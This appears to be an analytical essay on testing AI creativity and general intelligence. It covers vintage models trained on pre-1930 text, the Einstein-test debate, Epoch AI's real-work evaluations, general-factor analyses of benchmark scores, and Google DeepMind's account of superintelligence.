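This result would be hard to explain as recall, but people had been reversing ciphers for centuries before 1930. Talkie applied an old idea in a notation that wasn't in its training data, and that kind of generalisation is weak evidence of whether it could form a new idea.

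To test how well talkie predicts historical events, the same researchers took nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times* and calculated talkie's surprise at each, in bits per byte of text. Surprise rose after 1930, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They hope to use larger models to learn how forecasting improves with size. But surprise is an imperfect measure of forecasting because unfamiliar names and words also raise it. Even if a model predicted with certainty that people would reach the Moon, the names "Apollo 11" and "Neil Armstrong" would still raise its surprise.

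Talkie's answers also include some facts from after its training cutoff. When someone asked it who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his laws. It can give a few details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later text can get into the training data because old books can have modern introductions and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. These leaks hardly matter in a chat about etiquette, but one popular article about curved space could ruin an Einstein test.

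Its creators planned to release a model at GPT-3's level in summer 2026, but it doesn't seem to have appeared. *Chronologic* (2026), a September benchmark of how well models represent the past, still used the 13-billion-parameter version.

### Physics problems for a model from 1900

Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis comes closer to Hassabis's proposal. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev et al., 2026) cites it as an attempt at the test. Hla trained GPT-1900, a 3.3-billion-parameter model, on 22 billion tokens of old text and then on physics books. According to his model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he then used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about experiments that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain.

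One of these is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light knocks out more electrons at the same speed, and that speed depends on the light's colour. If light were simply a wave, brighter light should knock them out faster. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light comes in packets whose energy depends on colour. The other problems on the card are the glow of hot objects and radioactive decay. The prompts present the evidence, and the model has to explain why the old physics fails. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later one did better.

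The score is difficult to interpret, partly because the model may have read the answers to two of the three problems. Hla built the physics versions on a model described in another card, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, and that model's training included physics texts from up to 1905. Max Planck had published his formula for the glow of hot objects in 1900, and by 1902 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy had explained radioactivity as atoms turning into other atoms. Hla also made a cleaner version, evidently because of this problem. Its card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, notes that the standard base model contains some text from after 1900. He also made *GPT-1905*, whose training covers Planck's early work but not special relativity.

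Reinforcement learning can also introduce hindsight. Whoever designs the reward knows which explanations turned out to be right, and rewarding those explanations steers the model towards them even if its training text contains no modern sentences. The prompts add hindsight too, because they start from the experiments that contradicted the old theories. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained results and didn't know which ones would matter.

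### Keeping the present out

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to solve part of this problem in *A Language Model from 1913*. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.2 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens dated 1700 to 1913. The difficulty comes after the base stage, when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. They usually train it on answers written by a modern model, as Hla did, which brings in modern vocabulary and ways of thinking. Levine and colleagues at first avoided ready-made modern answers, but used Claude as a judge and later as a conversation partner. After this training, an earlier version of talkie produced listicles in conversation.

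Luo and colleagues instead built every answer from a passage in an old document. Software rejected an answer if it contained any word that wasn't in the passage or on a short list of function words, such as "the" and "thou". The questions were less strictly tied to old text, because Claude wrote the first thousand and people checked them.

Even so, TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both to journals that began before 1913 and continued publishing. The library had filed every volume of a journal under the year of its first, so later volumes were mistaken for pre-1913 text.

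They asked the vintage models about more than a thousand events from after their cutoffs, and at most 0.9% of the answers showed knowledge of the event. That is reassuring, but the test can detect only leaks that a model can recall. Talkie correctly described and dated only about a third of the events from before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM only 6%, so these models would also fail to recall most of the later events that had leaked into their training data.

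### How weak the vintage models are

Luo and colleagues also gave several base models the same multiple-choice tests. ARC consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag is the choose-the-ending test that GPT-4 nearly mastered. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
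| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Before its physics training, GPT-1900 was guessing on the harder science questions, so we can't conclude much from its failure to develop quantum theory. Talkie is roughly as good as GPT-2, which gave useless answers when Bender and Koller asked it for help with a bear attack.

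The tests are a bit unfair to models trained on old books, because they use modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote suitable HellaSwag questions in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%, which still left Qwen 14 points ahead. In *Chronologic*, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98% on knowledge questions and the chat version of talkie scored 23%, although talkie was slightly better at passing for an authentic writer of the period.

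Part of the problem is the quality of the text. Somebody has to scan every old page and convert it with software, which turns "the Emerald City" into something like "the Emerald Cit4". Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such text learn only 30% as efficiently as models trained on copies typed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to about 70%. Newer software converts the pages more accurately but sometimes inserts modern facts that aren't on the page, which defeats the purpose of training only on old text.

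Language is another problem, especially for the Einstein test. Talkie and TypewriterLM learned mainly from English, while Einstein published in German and read much of his physics in it. An English-only model with a 1911 cutoff would have to repeat his discovery without having seen much of the physics he read.

### The abstraction barrier

The abstraction barrier is the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts can't form fundamentally new ones. If it is real, a 1911 model would fail the Einstein test at any size. Genewein and colleagues credit the hypothesis to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. He argues that a computer manipulates symbols, but someone who experiences the world has to decide which of its features the symbols stand for, so computation alone can't discover a new basic concept. The complaint, as *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) summarises it, is that computational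 systems often presuppose the abstractions people say they generate.

Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. Current models inherited the concept of force from people who had spent centuries observing things and testing ideas. Rapid progress on benchmarks might therefore reflect mastery of what humans already understand, and would then be little evidence of whether models can go further.

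The guess about the pre-Newtonian model is surely right, but it applies equally to a pre-Newtonian person. Nobody alive in 1660 could have reached general relativity by thinking alone, however long they lived. It took generations of people and many experiments. The thought experiment would be evidence for a barrier specific to machines only if the machine had the same centuries, colleagues and telescopes and still failed.

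Vafa and colleagues' transformer, which predicted orbits accurately without learning the law of gravity, fits the claim that predicting human text does little to make a model invent concepts. The stronger claim, that no computation could invent them, is hard to reconcile with AlphaZero, which found new chess strategies without any human games. Lerchner could answer that people had already turned chess into symbols by defining the pieces and squares. But a camera and some software also turn the world into symbols, and it isn't obvious why a system that learns from its own camera would need somebody else to have the experiences.

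*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) tries to express a related limit mathematically. It defines the region of inputs and outputs that a model's training data covers, dates each item, and argues that the model's knowledge is strictly confined within the resulting boundary. The paper is about scientific data, where it has a point, because reading can't reveal the result of an experiment that nobody has done. Physicists face the same restriction. General relativity contained no new data, so a limit on generating data wouldn't have stopped Einstein from developing it.

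### Zahavy's missing leap

Zahavy's argument is narrower and easier to test. He divides reasoning into three kinds, following the philosopher Charles Peirce. Suppose your car won't start:

- Deduction applies a rule to a case. Flat batteries stop cars from starting, and this battery is flat, so the car won't start.
- Induction gets the rule from many cases. Every car with a flat battery has failed to start, so flat batteries probably stop cars from starting.
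- Abduction finds an explanation for something surprising. The car won't start, so perhaps the battery is flat.

He accepts that language models are capable of the first two. He thinks a modern model given the assumptions Einstein had in 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity, and perhaps catch Grossmann's error. But he denies that language models can make the abductive leap from experience to new axioms.

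He argues that induction couldn't have produced the theory because Newton's laws left almost no errors to learn from. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that objects of different materials fall at the same rate. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors might have added Vulcan to account for the drift and kept Newton's laws.

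Deduction couldn't have produced it either, since deduction needs axioms to start from. Zahavy thinks Einstein got his axioms from imagined physical experience. In the famous example, a physicist stands in a closed box that is accelerating through deep space. When she lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor reaches both at once, as if they had fallen side by side. Zahavy holds that a system without senses can't run this kind of simulation. He proposes giving the system a world model in which it can intervene, for instance by cutting the cable of a lift to see what happens.

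The point about missing errors is strong against a model that only predicts, because training would have nothing to reinforce, as with the hash function. But a contradiction between two theories is also a sign that something is wrong. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light. Several physicists besides Einstein saw this conflict and tried to fix it. Zahavy accepts that an AI could find such contradictions by searching the literature, though he thinks choosing the right repair takes something more.

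His argument that language models can't do abduction is weaker. They do everyday abduction whenever they find the cause of a bug. Zahavy concedes that the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver infers a hidden rule from a few coloured grids, require an abductive leap, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% on the original set in late 2024. So his claim has to rest on the physical sensation. Yet the story of the box takes only a paragraph to tell, and readers can follow it without having been in a rocket. It relies on the fact that everything falls at the same rate, which had been in books for centuries. Einstein may well have needed to imagine the fall, but there may be other ways to find the idea.

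Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences and says that the simulation would have to take another form in mathematics. The 2026 proofs therefore don't refute his proposal, even though at least one seems to contain a new concept.

### Ideas are cheap, good ones aren't

Shalyt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They sort discoveries in physics into three categories: new solutions or capabilities, such as the transistor or AI's predictions of protein shapes; new laws or equations, such as Kepler's laws; and new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as calculus. They find AI discoveries in the first two categories but none in the third, as of July 2026. They also point out that the best-known AI successes have moved away from explicit equations towards accurate predictions that nobody can explain, which is roughly the opposite of how physics developed.

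Unlike Lerchner, they see no fundamental limit on machine creativity. A computer can keep generating novel ideas, but it is hard to guess which one deserves ten years of work. They think top physicists have a feeling for this that they rarely write down, so models have little to learn it from. Training may even make models' judgment worse, because it pushes them towards what most experts would accept, and most experts in 1911 would have advised Einstein not to try to replace Newton's theory of gravity.

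If they are right, the obstacle is judgement, and it could shrink as models get more practice at research, which makes it much less permanent than Lerchner's.

### Papers the model hasn't read

Like a vintage model, any language model can be tested on work published after its training cutoff. This autumn's papers are new to a model trained on text up to last spring, just as the helicopter patent of 1935 is new to talkie. Testing current models on new science therefore avoids the badly scanned training text and tiny networks of vintage models.

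*InquiTree* (2026) offers a way to score such tests. It turns research papers into trees of connected questions and measures how much of each tree an AI agent covers. GPT-5 did best, covering 35% at its lowest reasoning setting and 32% at its highest, so thinking for longer didn't help. The models tested are from 2025, and today's leading models are much stronger.

A model may have read the findings of an older paper, so its score may reflect memory as well as investigation. If it does worse on papers published after its training cutoff, memory was probably helping with the older ones, although the newer papers may be harder. Most papers are also ordinary science, so a model could do very well on this year's papers and still never have the sort of idea that appears once in a generation.

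### What would count for or against the barrier

A success would be more informative than a failure, because it would count as evidence whatever the model's size. If a model of talkie's size, with no later text leaked into its training data, described something like Alan Turing's universal computing machine of 1936, that would be strong evidence against the barrier, and the model's weakness would make the result more impressive.

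A vintage model's failure means little unless the model is good enough that an inability to form new concepts is the most likely explanation. The GPT-3-level model that Levine and colleagues planned would be far too weak. The original GPT-3 was trained on many descriptions of relativity and still couldn't do original physics. For a failure to support the barrier, a vintage model should first do well on difficult mathematics and physics exams from its period and be able to derive Einstein's 1915 equations when given his assumptions. If that model made thousands of attempts and never proposed curved space and time, or any comparable idea from other fields, it probably couldn't form new concepts.

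Old books alone probably can't produce such a model with current methods. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for something like the original ChatGPT. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion tokens suits a network of about 50 billion parameters. A 1911 cutoff would leave fewer tokens. Adding reinforcement learning on pure mathematics might get round this, because a proof checker can give the rewards without using any physics. The choice of problems could still give hints, particularly if many of them involved curved geometry.

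A simulator would help distinguish the explanations. Zahavy would expect a text-only model to fail and a model with a good interactive world model to have a chance. If the model with the world model succeeded, Zahavy would be right about the remedy, and Lerchner's ambitious claim would be wrong, because a simulated world is only computation. If the text-only model succeeded, both Zahavy and Lerchner would be wrong.

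Shalyt and colleagues suggest testing systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws that nobody can have read about. Such tests would also help us judge whether physics has run out of simple theories that anyone can test. If AI systems could find the laws of invented worlds and rediscover relativity from old books, but still found no comparable new theory of the real universe, the reason might be that no simple, testable ones are left.

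## Epoch AI's test of real work, and whether intelligence is one quantity

The Einstein test requires an idea that perhaps one physicist in thousands could have had. Most intellectual work is more ordinary, and Epoch AI has tested models on some of it. Epoch, which also publishes the index that combines many benchmarks into one scale, gives models tasks that its own staff do regularly and judges the results by the standard it applies to people.

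In November 2026, Hong reported results for six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's index. None of the six met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a 17-point gap between two models that scored about the same on the index.

### How Epoch marked the work

Epoch had run an earlier round in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe its 11 tasks, which covered graphic design, experiment planning, short research reports, interactive data tools and research on AI data centres. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It attempted each task once, without help.

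Epoch scored the results against a rubric, a list of what it would look for in an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 65% means the work met 65% of the items, and that Epoch could hand a task over to a model only at 100%. The models may be meeting the easy items, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that automation is 65% complete.

A careful junior researcher would probably have caught some of the mistakes. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's house style. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at anything that called for judgement.

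In November, Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference may be the most serious weakness, because a model that can't tell which of two charts is better can't improve its own. In mathematics, by contrast, a proof checker would reject the worse attempt.

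Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, though not as well as an employee. No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses tasks. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will keep failing the rest.

### Level on the index, 17 points apart

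The October index scores below come from Mantell and Stewart, and the score for Fable 5.2 comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable 5.2.

| Developer and models | Index, October | Work, October | Index, November | Work, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Fable 5.1, then Fable 5.2 | 166 | 65% | 174 | 82% |
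| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra | 169 | 65% | about 174 | 65% |

If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's newer model gained about five points on the index but did no better on the work test, while Anthropic's improved on both. Someone who knew only the index scores would have expected both companies' models to improve on the work test.

The exact size of the gap is less reliable. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, failing two tasks completely would lower a model's score by 18 points, so a couple of unlucky runs could account for most of the gap. The models also finished in the opposite order on another test of professional work, which Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. It used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they judged it bad at software engineering.

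So it isn't clear that Fable 5.2 is the better worker in general, since the answer depends on the work. This makes it harder to say how far a future system would exceed humans. If two models can be equal on one respectable measure and far apart on another, "intellectual capacity relative to humans" may not be a single quantity that can be extrapolated.

### What one number can capture

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether human intelligence is one quantity. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Psychologists usually measure this with correlation, which is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together along a straight line. Across a wide range of mental tests, the average correlation between two tests is about 0.45 to 0.5.

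Factor analysis looks for a few underlying scores that would account for all these correlations. In the simplest case, where every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, a single number can capture this share of the differences between people:

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With 12 tests and a correlation of 0.45, the share is about 50%. It would be about 8% if the tests were uncorrelated and 100% if they were perfectly correlated. Psychologists find that one general factor, which they call g, accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's scores. The rest comes from narrower abilities and chance.

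Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, treated language models as test-takers. They removed near-copies from a public collection of models and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. The models' scores on different tests were correlated even more strongly than people's are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the general factor's share as 65.6%.

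Two newer analyses found larger shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, 19 of which had results on all five of his core tests.

| Who took the tests | Number of tests | Share of variation in one factor |
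|---|---|---|
| People | varies | 40% to 50% |
| 591 models (Ilić and Gignac) | 12 | 66% |
| 156 models (*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*) | 10 | 75% |
| 19 models (Krakauer) | 5 | 90% |

These shares depend on which models and tests the researchers chose, so they don't show a trend. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes an earlier study of 29 models that needed three factors, the largest of which explained only 33% of the variation that the tests shared. Greg Burnham at Epoch AI found a second pattern besides the general one when he analysed benchmark scores in 2025. He called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models stood out as good at working as agents and relatively weak at mathematics and images. Still, one number evidently predicts a model's score on a typical benchmark fairly well.

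### Why a common factor might only be a budget

Among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet have larger vocabularies, because both grow with age. The correlation is not evidence that feet and vocabulary draw on a common ability. For a language model, the counterpart to age is the computing power, data and effort that went into its training.

This alone could produce a very large general factor. Suppose five tests require completely separate skills, but scores on each test have a 0.9 correlation with the size of the training budget. Any two tests will then have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the formula gives a general factor of 85%, close to Krakauer's 90%.

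Krakauer gives several reasons to suspect something like this. The models he studied came out in sequence, each built to improve on earlier ones, so the later models are better than the early ones at everything. They learned from overlapping web text, and developers work to raise their scores on the same well-known tests. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters had higher general scores, with diminishing returns. They called their factor "artificial general ability" because it might reflect what models have learned more than how well they can think.

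The meaning of g in people is disputed too. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that each mental test draws on many small abilities, and that scores on different tests correlate because the tests draw on some of the same ones. If he was right, g doesn't reflect a single faculty. But language models differ far more in size than human brains do, and the amount of text they are trained on varies far more than the amount people read. These differences therefore can't explain as much of the general factor in people as in models.

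A factor that came entirely from budgets would support step 3 of the inference, since it would mean that better inputs raise many abilities at once. But it would give no reason to think that a developer could improve one central faculty and thereby improve all the others. DeepSeek's R1-Zero suggests that this doesn't happen reliably, as its training in mathematics did little to improve its answers to everyday requests.

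Krakauer also looked at whether the general factor changed over time. On four tests, it explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began releasing reasoning models. He takes this as a sign of growing specialisation. However, the last group contains just four models, and with random scores for four models on four tests, the first factor would explain about 60% of the variation on average. Models were also scoring close to the maximum on some of the tests, which leaves few differences to correlate. Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm the change.

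A more basic limit of all these studies is that factor analysis measures only differences between models, so it can't detect an ability that every model lacks. If no model could remember last week's work, all of them would score zero on a test of it, and adding that test wouldn't change the strength of the general factor. Even if one factor explains 90% of the differences among models, they could all share large gaps, and the factor doesn't measure how any of them compares with people.

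### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, that it is a mistake to picture intelligence as a line running from below human level to above it. They build on Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which far exceed people in some ways and fall far short in others. They point out that even the familiar chart of intelligence growing exponentially needs a vertical axis on which every mind has a place.

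They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It is more general when it works for a wider range of goals and environments. But there are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them. Suppose people score 100 at both mathematics and design, and a machine scores 200 at mathematics and 50 at design. With equal weights the machine averages 125, which is superhuman, but if design counts four times as much as mathematics, it averages 80, which is below the human score.

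Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that using humans as the standard doesn't solve this, because our abilities are an odd selection. We learn languages easily but reason badly about abstract propositions. We can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea. They call a mind more "familiar" or more "strange" depending on how closely it works like ours, and they expect AI to stay strange.

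Part of their advice is hard to dispute. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but this doesn't prove that it lacks general intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't prove that people lack it. Nor does an excellent result on an IQ test show that a machine has the other abilities that go with a high IQ in people. Critics who cite silly mistakes and enthusiasts who cite exam results both assume that one ability is a reliable guide to the rest.

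Someone can accept all this and still defend the idea of superintelligence. If one system is better than another at every task, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted, so no single scale is necessary. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are hard to rank because their strengths differ, but any sensible weighting would put both far above GPT-3. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence relies on this kind of comparison, since it requires greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains of interest.

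Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case is also conditional. They write that a single scale loses a lot of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak", but among language models the correlations are strong. They could fairly answer that these correlations are between tests people wrote for language models, which leave out most of what a mind can do. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal measure avoids human tests by averaging over all computable environments, but they still had to choose how to weight those environments.

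They expect people to keep some advantages as long as our architecture differs from AI's, but this doesn't follow from the rest of their argument. Even if a machine's design gives it a different profile of abilities, its weakest ability could still exceed our strongest. Pocket calculators work nothing like brains, yet they beat people at every kind of long multiplication. We don't know whether the same will happen with research design, and we can't work it out from how many dimensions intelligence has.

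### Scoring one ability at a time

Researchers can report several scores if a single one hides too much. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI in ten areas, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth up to 10 percentage points. They adapted these areas from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which psychologists built from decades of human test results.

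GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but only 4 out of 10 in visual processing and zero in storing new long-term memories. These separate scores are more useful than the total because they show which abilities would have to improve.

The cap of 10 points per area stops excellent mathematics from making up for a lack of memory, but it also stops the scale from measuring superhuman ability. A model that settles famous conjectures gets the same 10 points for mathematics as one that could pass a good school-leaver's exam. We can therefore use the total to see when a machine has caught up with an educated adult, but not to estimate how far beyond one it might go.

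Hendrycks and colleagues chose to add up the scores for the ten areas. A zero in one area therefore lowers the total by only 10 points, although a colleague who forgot everything overnight would be more than 10% less useful. If we multiplied the scores instead, GPT-5 would get zero overall. A commenter on Hong and colleagues' post cites a method in between, which penalises uneven profiles and reduces GPT-5's score from 57% to about 24%. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect, none of these rules is obviously right. Adding suits someone who wants help with separate tasks, while multiplying suits someone who wants to leave the machine in charge of a whole job.

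### Learning a game without the rules

Another response to unevenness is to test how well a system learns new abilities. François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce for any known task with enough training data. He designed the ARC puzzles to measure how well a system copes with tasks it hasn't practised. If a machine could learn anything quickly, gaps in what it already knew would matter much less.

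The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. Players have to experiment to learn what each control does, what counts as winning and how to win. People can solve the games without training, while the leading models scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists that model's score as 99.9%.

MindStudio, which sells software for building AI agents, notes that OpenAI used an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between steps. Older models in OpenAI's comparison ran under less favourable conditions, so the chart exaggerates how much of the jump came from the model itself. The adapter doesn't make the test unfair, though, because products such as ChatGPT normally preserve reasoning this way. According to MindStudio, the ARC Prize team considers the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of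 general intelligence.

GPT-6 Astra's other results support that caution. In Epoch's October round, it mistook its own faulty settings for a discovery. Being able to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game evidently doesn't make a model an expert at a complicated one either. Mantell and Stewart report that in Slay the Spire, a card-based strategy game, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. In the sequel, which came out this year and which models know less about, it won 35% of runs at the hardest difficulty, while top players win about 95%.

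ARC-AGI-3 also shows the risk of basing a forecast on a current weakness. In March it looked like a clear example of a task that people find easy and language models can't do, but by October a model had scored close to the maximum.

### Abilities, averages and weakest links

The unevenness of AI's abilities matters least for forecasts about particular abilities. The claim that AI will far exceed people at proving theorems doesn't assume that intelligence is one quantity, and it could be true even if every model were hopeless at graphic design. Testing such a forecast requires a measure that still works above the human level. Chess ratings and open mathematical problems still work there, but Epoch's rubric doesn't, because its scores stop at 100%.

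Forecasts about an average are still useful, but they support weaker conclusions. Because of the general factor, a model with a much higher index score will probably be better at most new tests. The general factor is a poor guide to small differences between models, as the two leading models show. An average can also pass the human level while some necessary ability stays near zero.

A whole job often fails if one part of it is done badly. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from simulated projects with thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks. Clients are somewhat less strict than a test that requires every criterion to be met. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase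 in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges found Fable 5's work at least as good as a professional's on 15.8% of real freelance projects. The best system scored 2.5% when that test began, though the newer models also had better supporting software.

Rates like these can stay low for a long time and then rise quickly, just as a model can complete a long proof once each step is reliable enough. If a task had 20 independent requirements and a model met each one 82% of the time, Fable 5.2's average in Epoch's test, it would complete the whole task about 2% of the time. At 95% it would succeed 36% of the time, and at 99% about 82%. Real requirements aren't independent, and the last few may be much harder than the others, so it's hard to predict from the trend in the average when a model's weakest abilities will stop limiting how often it completes whole tasks.

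A person can also supply the missing ability, as Alpöge did by choosing the strategy for the Riemann proof. So a system's strengths can have large effects even if it doesn't exceed us at everything.

Unevenness gives some support to the idea that a general intelligence would exceed people by a wide margin. If a general intelligence has to reach human level at nearly everything, it arrives only when one of its last weak abilities catches up, and by then its strongest ones will have had years to improve further. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote Schneider's remark that today's chatbots would have to be "dumbed down" in some respects to match an ordinary person. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick already calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". On this view, the first machine that could do everything a person can would already be far better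 than people at mathematics and programming, though it might only match them at judging which of two charts to publish.

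## Google DeepMind's account of the step from human level to superintelligence

The Google DeepMind study by Genewein and colleagues, published in June 2026 and since revised, gives the fullest account of what might happen once a machine matches people at nearly everything. They assume that developers will build such systems and can keep them safe, and they ask how much more capable the systems would become.

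### Where they set the bar

Google DeepMind defines human-level general intelligence as a system that does about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and a superintelligence as one that beats large groups of experts on virtually every task people care about. It imagines tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better in a tenth of the time. Google DeepMind chose 2010 because experts with newer technology could build a superintelligence first and then ask it for the answer.

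This is a stricter standard than most definitions set. A system with expert skill in every subject would not meet it, although no human has ever had that range. The standard is also almost impossible to test. One comparison would require ten thousand experts to work for ten years, which would cost $20 billion at $200,000 a year each. The Riemann hypothesis came close to being a natural test, since mathematicians had worked on it for well over a century, but it covers only one subject.

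### Measuring intelligence over all tasks

To describe what lies above the human level, the study uses a measure that two of its co-authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed in 2007. It averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

intelligence = the sum, over all tasks, of 2^(−K) × the expected reward on that task

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. A task with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one millionth. A simple task therefore counts for more than a complicated one, though complicated tasks are much more numerous.

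The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal. AIXI considers every computable theory of its surroundings and initially treats simpler ones as more likely. It updates these probabilities as it observes more, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but real programs can approximate it. Better approximations score higher, and the human level is not a special point on this scale.

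This shows that intelligence above ours is possible in principle, but not how far above ours it could be. Nobody can calculate the score of a person or a language model, so people could be near the bottom of the scale or fairly near the top. The score also depends on the programming language used for the descriptions, because a task with a short description in one language may have a long one in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that nobody has a neutral way to weight tasks applies here too.

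The theory applies more directly to text-only models. Predicting data and compressing it are the same skill, since a file takes up less space when software can guess most of it. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a huge network to predict internet text is a feasible way to approximate AIXI's universal predictor, and that developers can then add planning. If so, text prediction is part of a recipe with no built-in limit at human level. Genewein and colleagues call this argument neither complete nor conclusive, and the transformer that predicted orbits without finding gravity illustrates why. An ideal predictor would have found the simplest law behind the orbits, but the transformer learned another way to predict them.

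### What computers have that brains don't

The study lists six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow with computing power:

- They can take in and produce information much faster. Current models read several books in seconds.
- They can think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once.
- They can hold far more in working memory and memorise large parts of the internet.
- They can move to better hardware, even while running.
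- Their owners can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned.
- They can share experience directly, so that one copy's training improves all the others.

Most of these would make a system faster or allow more copies of it. A larger working memory is the most likely to make it think better, because someone who could keep a whole field in mind might notice connections that nobody else can. But greater capacity could also be a drawback. Genewein and colleagues describe the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine without that limit may have less need to work out what matters.

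### Ten times more computing power a year

Their forecast starts with effective compute, which has three sources of growth. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. Multiplying the three gives

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10^10, or ten billion.

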